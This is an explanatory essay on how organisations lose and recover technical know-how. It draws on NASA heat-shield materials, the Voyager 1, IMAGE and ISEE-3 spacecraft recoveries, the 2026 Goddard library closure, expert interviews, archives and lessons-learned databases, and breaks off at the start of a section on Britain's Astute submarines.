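Remaking Avcoat meant recovering a whole process, whereas the process for making PICA survived but manufacturers stopped making the fibre that went into it. Engineers at Ames invented PICA in the mid-1990s. It protected the capsule that brought back comet dust on the Stardust mission, and later the rovers that landed on Mars in 2012 and 2021. It is a rigid, porous block of carbon fibre with phenolic resin filling the gaps. Fiber Materials Inc (FMI), a company in Maine, made the carbon by heating rayon, a textile fibre made from wood pulp. FMI sold the same kind of carbon block, as FiberForm, to line industrial ovens.

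NASA's rayon supply failed twice. Liberty, the American supplier, stopped production in the mid-2000s, as Stackpoole, Venkatapathy and Violette recount in *Sustaining PICA for future NASA Robotic Science Missions including NF-4 and Discovery*. FMI switched to rayon from the Spanish company Sniace, but that became unavailable too. The toxic by-products of making rayon had driven producers in the United States and Europe out of the business. FMI bought enough Spanish rayon for the next Mars rover, and NASA decided to buy the rest, turn it into carbon and store it.

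FMI could look to Asia for rayon good enough for ovens, but a heat shield has stricter requirements. For each new fibre, engineers must check the finished material's density, strength and heat conduction, and how fast it wears away. They may also have to rebuild the data they use to decide how thick a shield should be. NASA therefore wanted a fibre that would stay on the market. It chose lyocell, which is made from wood pulp like rayon, but with a non-toxic solvent that manufacturers almost entirely recycle. Lyocell is also used in clothing, baby wipes and nappies, so its production would not depend on NASA's orders.

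Stackpoole and colleagues compared PICA made from lyocell with the older kind made from rayon. In an arc jet at the lowest of three heating levels, the lyocell version lost 3.79 millimetres and the rayon version 3.89, a difference smaller than the measurement error. The lyocell version was about 30 per cent stronger along the plane of the fibres and 11 per cent weaker through its thickness. It conducted about a quarter less heat at the lower of two test temperatures, though still within the range of earlier production. The researchers called it a likely "drop in" replacement, but they had tested only a few samples from three blocks and said more work was needed.

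The team was surprised to find that the surface of the lyocell version was about 50°C hotter in every run, and its char was a slightly different colour afterwards. Chemical analysis found extra titanium. Lyocell makers add a little titanium dioxide, a white powder, to make the fibre less shiny, and it had probably changed how well the surface radiated heat. A heat shield engineer would not have thought to forbid an additive used to improve the look of clothes. The team found the problem because they tested the old and new materials side by side before anyone needed the new one for a mission. They could avoid it because lyocell without the additive was on sale.

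The new fibre did not secure the supply for long. In 2019 FMI announced that it would stop making FiberForm, the carbon blocks produced from the rayon, because the commercial market no longer justified it. The agency worked with FMI to set up production for NASA missions and bought enough FiberForm for Dragonfly, a probe to Saturn's moon Titan. Venkatapathy and colleagues warned that with no production planned after 2024, skills would fade "even if equipment & documentation remain in place". NASA has since developed a version of PICA based on carbon felt and is passing the technology to several companies, which may spread the risk.

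### Tiles from a 1990s stockpile

To deal with the supplier problem, NASA also stockpiled raw material. During the 1990s it bought enough fibre and other ingredients for the shuttle's ceramic tiles to last the whole programme. It has gone on using them for Orion, whose sides carry about 1,300 tiles of a type that NASA developed for the shuttle. The stockpile will run out during the planned Artemis flights.

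Caldwell, Marshall and colleagues reported in a May 2025 presentation, *Reusable Thermal Protection Material Development*, that modern raw materials behave differently during processing and produce tiles with poorer properties. A lack of people alone cannot explain the difference, because the Kennedy workshop that made shuttle tiles now makes Orion's, and Lockheed kept many of the shuttle technicians. But the presentation lists personnel and know-how, along with suppliers and equipment, among the industry's losses since the shuttle.

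The old specifications did not help much in finding the cause, because they mostly describe the properties of a whole tile, such as its strength and overall composition. The team found that composition did not account for the variation between samples, so they examined the structure by cutting slices 4 millimetres thick and photographing them with light shining through. The pictures showed empty spaces and clumps of silicon carbide, and the amount of each matched which batches were strongest and weakest. A stockpile had let NASA go for decades without finding out which features of the old fibres mattered.

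### The carbon phenolic that nobody could make

Probes that enter the atmospheres of Venus or Jupiter need a tougher heat shield material than PICA. In the 1970s NASA protected its Pioneer Venus probes, which faced heating about ten times as intense as Apollo's, with a specific version of a dense carbon phenolic that the US military used. The Galileo probe to Jupiter, launched in 1989, needed a version that could survive heating roughly ten times as intense as the Pioneer Venus probes faced. NASA then had no planned mission that required the material, and stopped making it.

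In the late 1990s, as interest in planetary probes revived, NASA found that it could no longer make this carbon phenolic. Morgan and Marshall, in *NASA TPS Capability for Astrobiology Missions*, write that the country had lost both its source of the right rayon and the know-how for this version. The military's continued use of related materials had preserved neither. The nose of each probe needed carbon phenolic moulded from chopped cloth, a kind nobody had made for flight since the 1980s.

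NASA could probably have solved the fibre problem. In the early 2000s, Ames and a research partner made dense carbon phenolic from lyocell yarn, and in tests it wore away about as well as the original. But after workshops with the military and industry in 2010 and 2012, NASA decided to develop a different material. It judged that if it restarted production of the old one, it could not sustain it, because only NASA's occasional probes needed the material.

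The replacement for carbon phenolic is HEEET (Heatshield for Extreme Entry Environment Technology). A loom weaves carbon yarn in three dimensions into a thick material with two interlocked layers. The outer layer wears away, and the inner one, a blend of carbon and phenolic fibres, insulates the probe. Designers can adjust the thickness of each layer to suit the destination. Venkatapathy and colleagues rate HEEET about 50 per cent more mass-efficient than carbon phenolic. It also lets a probe enter at a shallower angle and slow down less violently.

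Between 2014 and 2019 NASA developed HEEET until a prototype worked in realistic test conditions. HEEET lacks carbon phenolic's flight record, because carbon phenolic had already survived Venus and Jupiter, and the full two-layer HEEET has not flown to either. The work also had an unplanned benefit, as engineers found that the inner layer performed very well by itself. NASA and its industrial partners built a loom large enough to weave that layer as a single-piece heat shield. NASA chose this version for the capsule that would bring samples back from Mars, and a private Venus probe by Rocket Lab and MIT also uses the inner layer.

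The new material depends on a narrow base of suppliers and specialists, just as the old one did. Venakatapathy and colleagues expected no mission to need two-layer HEEET before about 2030. They warned that without a mission, NASA and its suppliers would gradually lose the skills to weave it, fit it to a spacecraft and design with it. The loom at Bally Ribbon Mills, which wove the material, was also at risk if it stood idle. They proposed checking every year that the loom and yarn were still available, and every few years making a small batch of yarn, weaving a narrow strip and joining a few tiles to test the seams.

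By 2025, Morgan and Marshall reported, the weaver had finished all the work for current missions and would now make changes to suit other customers. Probes to Saturn and Uranus would need woven heat shields, but such missions are rare, and manufacturers have no obligation to wait for them. The two engineers recommended that NASA keep its own specialists, who could revive a material or develop an alternative when a supplier left. Both work in the group they want NASA to preserve, so they have an interest in the advice. But the history of PICA supports them, because NASA staff identified lyocell as a replacement and helped FMI keep production going.

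## Running old spacecraft after their designers have gone

The engineers who run Voyager 1, a probe that NASA launched in 1977, can look for faults only by studying its radio signal. They can't cut up a sample or blast it with hot gas, as NASA's heat shield engineers could. Most of the hardware the Voyager engineers depend on still works, and they can send the probe new software. To do that safely, they need to know how the old software works and why earlier engineers wrote it that way.

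The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that nobody can recover the programmers' understanding of a program from its code and documents alone. If he was right, an organisation with complete files may still be unable to repair an old program properly once the people who understood it have gone.

### How a program can die while it still runs

Naur thought the main product of programming was the programmers' own understanding, which he called their theory of the program, whereas managers often treat a program as a text that any competent programmer can take over by reading. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that someone with a theory of an activity can do it, explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. For a payroll program, this would mean knowing which pay rule each piece of code deals with, why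 the code handles it that way, and where to change the code when the rule changes.

Documents can record much of this, but in Naur's view never all of it. To change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought people recognise such similarities as they recognise a face or a tune, without criteria they could write down. He therefore wanted new programmers to learn by working closely with those who already had the theory of the program, much as apprentices do to pick up tacit knowledge.

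Peter Naur's best evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it with the annotated code, a long written discussion of the design, and advice from the first group. But in several major cases, the second group's proposed additions ignored existing features that the documents discussed at length. The first group spotted these mistakes at once and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without the first group's advice, and after about ten years their additions had made the original design useless.

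Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that understands it breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, so the loss becomes apparent only when someone asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to recover the team's understanding from documentation alone, and advised new teams to discard the old code and solve the problem afresh.

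He softened this claim in the same passage. He thought a new team would almost always have some of the original knowledge, and warned that revival would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original. That warning makes sense only if a new team can form some theory. The compiler case is also less bleak than it sounds, because programmers kept modifying the compiler for years without the first group's help. Barn and Clark also object that a program may have several theories, and that people must be able to state them independently of the program. If so, a team with one fault to repair might need to understand only part of the program.

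### Voyager 1's corrupted memory

In November 2023 Voyager 1 stopped sending usable data. Its radio signal was steady but, according to Scientific American, carried only a repeating pattern of ones and zeros. NASA (2024) reported the following March that the trouble appeared to lie in the flight data subsystem (FDS), one of the probe's three computers. The FDS packages scientific measurements and engineering data about the probe for transmission to Earth, so its failure also cut off the readings that engineers would normally use to diagnose a fault. Bruce Waggoner of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the mission, said in the abstract of a talk, GVSU's *Saving Voyager 1*, that the team had "essentially no visibility" into the spacecraft's state.

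The team could still send commands, but had to wait about 45 hours for the result of each one. Even if the engineers had always replied immediately, they could have completed only about 80 exchanges in five months. They also had to avoid making things worse. NASA's Miles Hatfield, quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, said engineers often consult decades-old documents whose writers did not anticipate today's faults, and need time to work out what a new command will do.

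In early March 2024 the team sent a "poke", a command meant to make the FDS return the contents of its memory. On 3 March engineers noticed that one part of the data stream differed from the rest, which led them to a full memory readout. According to NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution*, the readout included the software code and its variables, the values that change with commands or the spacecraft's condition. The engineers compared the readout with what the memory should have held and confirmed that a small portion was corrupt. They traced the damage to a failed chip.

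These engineers had a more complete record than the team that scanned the F-1, because a memory readout contains the software exactly as it exists on the spacecraft, while a scan of a rocket engine leaves out the alloy and the order of the welds. The readout does not show why the programmers wrote the code that way.

Nobody could replace the chip, so the engineers divided the code it had held into pieces and put them in spare parts of the FDS memory. They had to find and correct every reference to the code's old addresses, since any program still using one would fail, and make sure the pieces still ran in the right order. The team sent the first change on 18 April and received readable engineering data two days later. Two of the four working science instruments then resumed sending data, and the probe was back to normal scientific work by June.

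### Who understood the spacecraft

JPL later advertised a public lecture, *Fixing Voyager*, which credited the repair to team members "both current and retired", along with trial and error and decades of experience. The repair therefore did not rely on documents alone. It is harder to tell how much the retired staff contributed, or how many had worked on the original design. Long service at JPL does not guarantee experience of that design. Waggoner had been there for 39 years when he gave his talk in February 2025, so he arrived about nine years after the launch.

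Voyager has also had a team throughout its flight, so newcomers could learn from the people they replaced. In Naur's terms, the program never died. The repair shows that a team can pass on enough understanding over nearly fifty years for its later members to make a difficult change.

The people who originally understood a machine can also be wrong about it, and later engineers who accept their conclusions without checking will inherit their mistakes. In 2004 Voyager's engineers decided that the probe's primary roll thrusters had failed for good, and switched to the backups. Kareem Badaruddin, the mission manager, told JPL that the team had a perfectly good backup and probably did not expect the mission to last another twenty years. When later engineers re-examined the decision, one of them suggested that a disturbance in the heaters' power circuits had in effect flipped a switch to the wrong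 position. The team brought the thrusters back into use in 2025.

### A second data failure in 2026

Voyager 1 loses about 4 watts of electrical power a year. In September 2026, engineers turned off three devices that help keep the probe warm and turned on three others that use less power (JPL, *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause*, 2026). They had to make all three swaps at once to keep the heat properly distributed. Without the swaps, they would have had to shut down another science instrument as early as summer 2027.

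On 18 and 19 October, ground antennas could not detect the probe. The signal returned on 20 October, before the team had sent any commands. Engineers found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and that the probe's fault-protection software had switched to the backups, as programmed. Badaruddin said nobody had seen the spacecraft do this before. The rules that earlier engineers had written into the software worked even though the current team did not yet know what had triggered them.

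On 14 November, four days before Voyager 1 was one light-day from Earth, its data stopped again. Ground stations received only the carrier, the radio wave that normally bears the data. The carrier's arrival showed that the probe's antenna still pointed at Earth and its transmitter still worked, according to Jspace News' *Voyager 1 passed one light-day amid a data outage* (2026). At the light-day event, Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, compared the fault to the one in 2023 and said she was confident that data would return (Foust, *Light-day journey*, 2026). On 27 November NASA was still trying to diagnose the problem (Tangermann, *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*, 2026).

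The team is using what it learned in 2023 and 2024. If the cause is similar, a much quicker diagnosis this time would be good evidence that the team kept that knowledge. A slow diagnosis would be weak evidence that it had lost the knowledge, because the fault may be different and sending a command and getting a reply now takes two full days. The earlier repair used some of the spare memory that a second one might need.

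### Reassembling a ground station for IMAGE

The IMAGE satellite, launched in 2000 to study how the solar wind affects the space around Earth, had no team for twelve years after NASA lost contact with it in December 2005. In January 2018 Scott Tilley, an amateur astronomer in British Columbia, picked up an unexpected signal and identified its source as IMAGE from the orbit. He then read in NASA's report on the failure that a long eclipse might restart the satellite, and realised that it had rebooted.

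NASA's *A Detailed Timeline of The IMAGE Mission Recovery* shows how much the recovery depended on people who had worked on the mission. Tilley emailed its lead scientist, James Burch, who told Richard Burley, the former mission director. That afternoon Lisa Rhoads, who used to schedule IMAGE's antenna time, recovered the last known files used to set up NASA's antennas to communicate with the satellite. She also told Burley which ground stations had closed since 2005.

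The equipment was a bigger obstacle. The mission's computers and operating systems no longer existed. Other missions still used its ground software, but NASA had moved it to a different operating system and updated it by about a dozen versions. Burley had 16-year-old data tapes but could not read them until he borrowed a spare tape reader from the SOHO solar observatory mission, launched in 1995.

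Engineers at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland had an incomplete list of the satellite's radio settings. On 29 January they tried different combinations for more than seven hours. The next day they found the right combination about 35 minutes after tracking began, and a NASA engineer read the satellite's identification number in the data. By 1 February the team could decode reports on the satellite's condition. They learned that its battery was full and that it was running on the half of its power unit that everyone had thought dead since 2004.

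The team took nine days from Tilley's email to decode this data. Sending commands was harder, and the team was still working on it on 7 February. It was also riskier, because a wrong command could damage the satellite, while a wrong guess about how to receive a signal would only waste time. To operate the instruments, NASA also had to re-create the original software and find a machine that could run it, according to Space.com's *Lost … and Found*.

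### ISEE-3 and the missing transmitter

The ISEE-3 spacecraft, launched in 1978, studied the solar wind and later flew past a comet. In 1986 its controllers put it on a course that would bring it past the Moon on 10 August 2014, when someone might return it to its old position between the Earth and the Sun. But after 1999 NASA shut the control centre and disposed of the special equipment for communicating with it, according to eoPortal. By the time the spacecraft came back, NASA had no transmitter that could command it and no money to build one.

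A volunteer group led by Dennis Wingo and Keith Cowing raised nearly $160,000 and got NASA's permission in May 2014 to contact ISEE-3. They did not have to rebuild the old radio equipment because they used a software-defined radio, in which a program does much of the work of specialised circuits. They still needed a powerful transmitter and a very large dish. The Planetary Society's *How Arecibo Observatory Transmits to the ISEE-3 Spacecraft* describes how a radio amateur in Germany built a power amplifier and the group used the 305-metre Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico. They made two-way contact with the spacecraft on 29 May.

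Robert Farquhar, who had worked on the mission at NASA and was by then 81, had kept much of the original paperwork, according to Popular Mechanics' *How to Resurrect a 35-Year-Old Spacecraft*. The group also had to hunt for parts for the communications system. Cowing told the magazine that he and Farquhar had gone through boxes in a storage unit, and that he had sent a box to California by overnight courier. Cowing disliked the label "citizen science" and told The Planetary Society that several of the team had designed or worked on spacecraft (*After decades of silence, a vintage spacecraft says hello to Earth*, 2014).

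On 2 July the group fired ISEE-3's thrusters for the first time since 1987. They had recovered enough knowledge to operate the spacecraft, but later firings failed, apparently because the nitrogen that pushed fuel out of the tanks was gone. The group lost contact with the spacecraft in September.

### How much understanding a repair needs

Each of these teams had help from someone who had worked on the mission, as Naur expected of almost any revival, so none of them attempted what he called impossible. The cases fit his claim but do not confirm it, because nobody tried the same work without such help. IMAGE and ISEE-3 are also fairly weak tests, since their teams mainly had to establish communication and send commands that the spacecraft could already carry out. Voyager's engineers had to change the program itself, which is the task Naur had in mind, but their team had never broken up.

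The cases do count against a stronger reading of the essay, that a team must recover all of the original understanding before it can do useful work. Voyager's engineers needed a reliable account of how the FDS stored and ran its code, but not every reason behind its design. The thrusters and IMAGE's power unit also show that a theory rebuilt from evidence can be more accurate than the original in places.

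Naur's warning about decay seems sounder. The next person to work on the FDS will have to understand both its original layout and the pieces that engineers scattered through its memory in 2024. That hardly matters for a probe that will run out of power before long, but such repairs would accumulate in a bank's accounts system, which staff may go on changing for decades. AI that can read old code may make the repairs easier to follow, though it would still need some record of why people made them.

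His advice to start afresh also worked for part of the ISEE-3 project. The volunteers built a different transmitter instead of restoring NASA's. They needed to know what signals the old spacecraft expected, but not how the original engineers had designed the equipment that sent them. An organisation that can't keep its whole system could at least keep a precise description of the signals, formats and commands that connect its parts. Farquhar did something like this by keeping the mission's paperwork.

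## Archives, interviews and lessons-learned databases

The ISEE-3 volunteers could consult the mission's paperwork because Robert Farquhar had kept much of it himself. An organisation that does not want to rely on such luck has to record knowledge deliberately. It can keep documents in archives and libraries, interview its experts, or have project teams write up their mistakes in a database for later teams to search.

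### What the law makes an agency keep

Under the Federal Records Act, a US government agency needs approval from the Archivist of the United States, who heads the National Archives, to destroy a record. Agencies usually get this approval in advance through a schedule, which lists types of record and sets a rule for each. Permanent records eventually go to the National Archives, and the agency may destroy temporary ones after a set period. NASA made its 1991 request to destroy Saturn log books and change orders under this system.

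The Act covers information that an agency makes or receives in its work. It excludes spare copies and library material that the agency keeps only for reference. An engineer's test log is a record, but the journal article she used to interpret the test is not, even if few other libraries have it. The law protects evidence of what the government did, which includes only some of what an engineer would need to repeat the work.

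### Closing the library at Goddard

NASA's largest research library was at Goddard Space Flight Center in Greenbelt, Maryland, where the agency builds science spacecraft. The library held about 127,000 items, including books, journals, technical reports and atlases, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Williams v. National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2026). Dave Williams, a planetary scientist who used the library for more than thirty years, told NPR that some of the journals dated back to the 1800s. Riddle (2026) reports in *Goddard Space Flight Center staff says library's closure degrades NASA's mission* that many of the documents existed only on paper. NASA stopped lending books in December 2025, gave its librarians 60 days to review the collection, and closed the library permanently on 2 January 2026.

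The librarians considered how often people used an item, how rare it was, whether NASA had another copy, and whether it fitted the agency's core missions. They set aside 11 boxes and 23 atlases for NASA's archives and about 575 technical reports for scanning. About 2,520 boxes were to go to Glenn Research Center in Ohio, where staff can request material electronically or on loan. Another 3,396 were to go to the General Services Administration, which disposes of government property and can offer it to state and local governments, sell it or destroy it.

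By that count, NASA planned to keep about 43 per cent of the boxes. Two employees had told the local Greenbelt News Review that only 10 to 15 per cent of the documents would be kept (*Loss of Library Hinders Research, Say Employees; Isaacman Says Not*). They may have been counting differently, or the plan may have changed, but the court's figure is more reliable because it comes from a sworn statement.

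Rarity and duplication are sensible tests of which records to keep, but frequency of use is a poor one for a programme that has stopped, because people rarely open its files until someone wants to restart it. In the mid-1990s a report on carbon phenolic heat shields would have seemed hardly worth keeping, only a few years before NASA needed it.

The employees also said that NASA had refused to let subject specialists advise the librarians, and that officials had called digitising the collection too expensive. One said that some of Goddard's work draws on technology that nobody has used since the space race. Another objected to relying on loans because researchers often have to read an article to find out it is the wrong one, which takes half an hour when they have the article to hand and can take days when they have to order it.

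Williams sued NASA in February, together with a colleague and the union that represents Goddard's engineers. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes how he restored data from old missions and needed the missions' technical manuals to check where the data came from and correct its descriptions. These are one side's allegations, but instrument readings do mean little to someone who doesn't know how the instrument worked.

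On the day of the closure, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, denied on social media that the agency was "tossing out" important material and said that researchers would still have what they needed. He wrote that NASA makes sure materials are "digitized, transferred to other libraries, or otherwise preserved" (quoted in The Banner). He also pointed staff to the federal interlibrary loan system.

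Isaacman had been less certain in private. In emails that NASA released in September, he asked aides two days before the post whether they were confident that nothing of technical or historical significance would be lost. A communications official wrote that he had told them the team was doing "a full inventory". But Schrader (2026) reports in *NASA boss questioned Goddard library review, emails show* that a Goddard manager had told colleagues two weeks earlier that GSA did not need a manifest, so crews could box up the surplus without listing it.

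The missing manifest may matter more than the number of boxes, because an engineer can look for another copy of a report only if she knows it existed. NASA could still identify what it discarded by comparing the library's catalogue with the list of what it kept, if both are complete. The plaintiffs asked the court to order an inventory, and on 29 April the judge denied their request for an injunction. He did not decide whether the librarians had chosen well what to keep, because private parties cannot use the Federal Records Act to challenge an agency's individual decisions about disposal.

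Much of the collection is probably safe elsewhere. Cowing, the editor of NASA Watch and one of the leaders of the ISEE-3 project, notes that many of the documents are already online or in university libraries, but that some NASA reports exist in only a few copies, or one. He and Dennis Wingo had earlier rescued the original image tapes from the 1960s Lunar Orbiter probes, which hardly anyone had used for decades and which JPL wanted to clear out of a warehouse. Their team of retirees and students recovered the pictures at a higher resolution than was possible in the 1960s.

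### Moving the laboratories

Goddard was also emptying laboratories, which hold knowledge that no library has, such as how a test bench is arranged and which instrument needs careful handling. In September 2025 managers told staff that they would carry out parts of a 20-year plan for the campus in six months, according to Space.com's *Maryland lawmakers demand answers for NASA changes at Goddard Space Flight Center*. Goddard's leaders later said they had relocated more than 300 technical and laboratory spaces, most of them by the end of March 2026.

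NPR reported the effects that September in *NASA rushed engineers out of their labs* (Eisner, 2026), in which employees said they had lost equipment and staff they needed to build spacecraft. *Goddard Is Having Downsizing Problems* (Cowing, 2026) quotes one of Eisner's examples, in which engineers launched a satellite called GRITSS in July without having been able to test its radio link to Earth, and scientists did not know whether it would do its job. This example shows a skipped test rather than forgotten know-how, although a team that has lost its test equipment will eventually lose practice in using it.

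NASA has responded to such complaints by saying that the closures are part of a long-standing "transformation effort". The NASA inspector general's *Review of Goddard Space Flight Center’s Transformation Efforts* partly supported this. It found that the moves generally followed the campus plan, but that poor communication had confused staff and made their work harder. Even a move that follows the plan can break up a working laboratory before anyone has written down how it was set up.

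People were leaving at the same time. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, reported in December 2026 that 841 NASA employees, 40 per cent of the workforce, had left the Greenbelt campus the year before. The safety and mission assurance group lost 48 per cent (Smith (2026), in *National Academies: NASA Goddard Needs A Vision, Trust Restored*). Cartier (2026) writes in *Cuts and Closures Compromised Goddard's Mission* that the loss of staff and the rapid moves had compromised Goddard's ability to see future missions through safely. In January 2026, NASA OIG (2026) had already told the agency to ensure that knowledge reached the next generation. With so many people leaving at once, interviews were one of the few quick ways left to do this.

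### How to interview an expert

Experts asked an open question such as "how do you make this part?" usually recite the official procedure. In a structured interview, the interviewer first reads the drawings and instructions and marks the places where they seem incomplete. She then asks the expert for one real case, such as the last casting he rejected, and goes over it several times. On the first pass she establishes what happened and in what order. On later passes she stops at each decision and asks what he noticed, what else he could have done, and what a beginner would have got wrong. He then corrects her write-up, and if there is time, somebody else tries to do the job from it.

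In a recorded walk-through, the expert does the task or handles the real part on camera while a colleague asks questions. Working with the object helps him remember, and the film records movements that he would never think to describe.

Experts leave things out partly because practice makes steps automatic. A skilled welder may no longer notice that he pauses before a corner. People also judge what to explain by what their usual listeners know. If everybody in the workshop kept the resin in a warm cupboard, nobody had to mention it, and the cupboard won't come up in an interview thirty years later. The TEA laser's short lead was this sort of detail.

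A newcomer who is about to do the job may be a better interviewer than a historian or a fellow expert, because she will ask about practical problems, such as resin that fails to cure. Interviewees' memories also need checking. Physicists in Glasgow found that a Russian colleague had misremembered the quality of his own crystal.

### The Apollo engineers at Stennis

On 25 April 2006, six veterans of Apollo's propulsion programmes spoke to staff at NASA's Stennis Space Center in Mississippi, which tests rocket engines. Together they covered the seven types of engine needed for the moon landings. Staff from three other NASA centres also attended. NASA was planning to return to the Moon, and the centre's director said he wanted the engineers working on the return to understand Apollo's testing lessons. *Remembering the Giants* (Fisher and Rahman, 2009) contains an edited transcript of the talks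 and the speakers' slides. Stennis also recorded the talks on DVD.

The speakers had rare experience. Robert Biggs, for example, had spent nine years as a development engineer on the F-1 and 34 more on the Space Shuttle's main engine. But a lecture is a poor way to get working detail from an engineer. Biggs began with Sputnik, the failed Vanguard launch and the U-2 spy plane, as suits a general audience. The foreword describes the book's subject as "not how one particular engine was built" but the persistence of the people who built the engines. Rocketdyne's own interviews at the end of F-1 production dealt with manufacture, and are likely to be more useful to someone trying to make an F-1.

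The talks are better at preserving the reasons behind requirements. Biggs explained that Rocketdyne began studying an engine with a million pounds of thrust for the Air Force in 1957, before there was a space programme, and thought it might be for a ballistic missile. A later engineer who knows where a requirement came from can judge whether she may change it. One interview with the right retired officer might have kept NNSA from trying to meet an obsolete requirement for the plastic in the B61 bomb.

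The seminars also came late, 33 years after the last Saturn V flew. Steve Fisher, who organised them, recalled how hard it was to bring together six retired people from four companies, and some of the speakers had first met only in 2004. An organisation that interviewed its engineers as the programme closed would find them in the same building and could have them point to the hardware as they explained it.

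### A weapons archive with a staff

Los Alamos preserves knowledge more continuously, because its scientists maintain weapons that they cannot test and so refer constantly to old results. Its National Security Research Center was set up in 2019 to hold tens of millions of items, from technical notebooks to films (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2026). The centre's librarians, archivists, historians and data engineers scan the collection, help researchers find things, and record what experts know.

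Most archives have more paper than anyone can index. Tiffany Clendenin, who manages the laboratory's document search tool, says her team calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue and index eight decades of documents. A report preserved in an unlabelled box is of little use. New equipment is speeding up the scanning, and in a trial with six boxes of records a fast scanner saved 36 hours of work. Staff interviewed weapons experts about which ideas and terms belonged together so that they could index documents by concept. Language models now do part of that job.

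Jason Kritter, who heads the division responsible for the archive, cites the records of the Rocky Flats plant as an example of old data that still matters. He writes that workers there documented every process in detail and that those records now help the laboratory make better decisions. He has an interest in praising the archive, and he gives no case in which a record saved a particular amount of time. Los Alamos still took many years to make pits of stockpile quality, and nobody knows how long it would have taken without the files.

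The Los Alamos scientist Mark Chadwick asked colleagues to revisit the laboratory's early research and write papers about it. They produced 46 on the Manhattan Project's experiments, and then 35 on early fusion work, of which 14 were unclassified (Spivey (2026), in *An academic approach*). Some of the papers annotate a single historical report, and others compare old measurements with modern ones. A scientist who has to explain a 1940s report to her colleagues soon finds out which parts she doesn't understand. If a retired designer can explain those parts to her, the report can be understood again. However, only people with security clearance can read most of the results.

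### NASA's lessons-learned database

A lessons-learned database is meant to record experience while a project is still running. NASA's Lessons Learned Information System is a searchable website that dates from the 1990s. A typical entry describes an event, the lesson staff drew from it, and a recommendation. After Artemis I, for example, an entry might recommend that future teams test heat shields at low heating rates as well as high ones.

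Two audits found that managers seldom used NASA's lessons-learned database. GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, surveyed NASA's programme and project managers for one of them, *Better Mechanisms Needed for Sharing Lessons Learned* (2002). NASA required managers to use the database, but they did not routinely identify, collect or share lessons, and many knew little about what other centres had learned. They said they lacked time and felt that the agency did not tolerate mistakes. Several suggested mentoring and storytelling as better ways to pass on experience.

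Ten years later, NASA's inspector general was more critical in *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012). Managers rarely consulted the database or contributed to it, and most centres had added little for several years. The inspector general blamed inconsistent policy, uneven funding and a lack of monitoring, and questioned whether the system was worth the roughly $750,000 NASA spent on it each year.

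NASA appointed a chief knowledge officer in 2012 and adopted a broader policy the following year. The policy treats the lessons-learned database as one tool among several, alongside case studies and meetings between engineers, in line with what managers had asked for in 2002. The database is still online, but it is unclear whether managers consult it more than they used to.

Better software would solve only part of this. To find an entry, an engineer has to suspect a problem and guess the words someone else used for it. The Orion team had no reason to search for "low heating", because they believed their tests were harsher than the flight. A lesson is more likely to reach the next project if someone turns it into a test requirement, which the team must meet whether or not they know the reason for it. But such rules accumulate and outlast their reasons, as the rule about the B61's plastic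 did.

A lessons-learned database also depends on people being willing to admit mistakes. The committee that examined Goddard in 2026 found that staff feared reprisal, whether or not any had taken place, and felt that managers no longer welcomed bad news. The managers surveyed in 2002 had described much the same worry.

### What each method can catch

The table sets each method against the four kinds of missing knowledge.

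| Method | Unrecorded detail | Tacit skill | Unrecognised detail | Lost or unreadable record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Only if someone noted it at the time, perhaps in a log book or photograph | No | Sometimes, if it holds measurements or samples that seemed pointless | Yes, if it keeps copies, an index and a way to read them |
| Interview | Yes, while the person's memory is good | A little, if someone films the work | Rarely, though an expert may remember the symptoms of past failures | Sometimes, if the expert can explain the notation or knows of another copy |
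| Lessons-learned database | Only if the omission has already caused trouble | No | Only after a failure has exposed it | No |

Details whose importance nobody recognises at the time are the hardest to plan for, but an archive can still preserve them by accident. For example, NASA's record of which parts of the Artemis I heat shield were permeable became useful only after the flight. Archivists should therefore keep raw test data, batch records, supplier details and a few samples of the material itself, even where these look less important than the design documents, which is roughly the opposite of what NASA planned for the Saturn files in 1991.

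Filming and interviews should come first, because labelled boxes can keep for years in a dry room, while a retired machinist may not be available that long. A manager with a small budget and a closing production line would therefore do best to film the work and interview the staff straight away, store the unsorted paper somewhere safe, and index it later. It costs little more to have a trainee do the job during the filming while the expert corrects her, and she will learn some of the skill.

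## Keeping people in practice

A trainee who is filmed doing a job once will start to lose the skill unless she does it again. An organisation can avoid this by continuing the work, so that each group of newcomers learns beside people who already know how to do it. Continuing the work also keeps suppliers, tools and inspectors busy, which interviews cannot do. But somebody has to pay for products or designs that nobody needs yet.

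Whether this is worth the money depends on four quantities. Let *c* be the yearly cost of keeping a team, minus the value of any useful work it does, and *n* the number of years until the real work resumes. Let *p* be the chance that it ever resumes, and *R* the extra cost of rebuilding the team from scratch. Ignoring interest, keeping the team is cheaper when

*c* × *n* < *p* × *R*

Managers usually know *c* fairly well but have to guess the rest. They learn *R* only by letting the team go, and even then they have to work out how much of the later overrun came from lost skill rather than other mistakes.

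### Britain's Astute submarines

Britain's Ministry of Defence signed the contract for the Astute class of nuclear-powered attack submarines in March 1997. Almost 20 years had passed since the design of the previous class, the Vanguard boats that carry Britain's nuclear missiles. Employment at the only British yard that builds such submarines, at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England, had fallen from more than 13,000 to about 3,000.

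The yard had taken on an oil supply ship and some amphibious ships to fill the gap. According to RAND, an American research organisation that studied the programme for the ministry, this work kept some people employed but did not maintain their submarine skills. It also competed with the Astute for the remaining designers.

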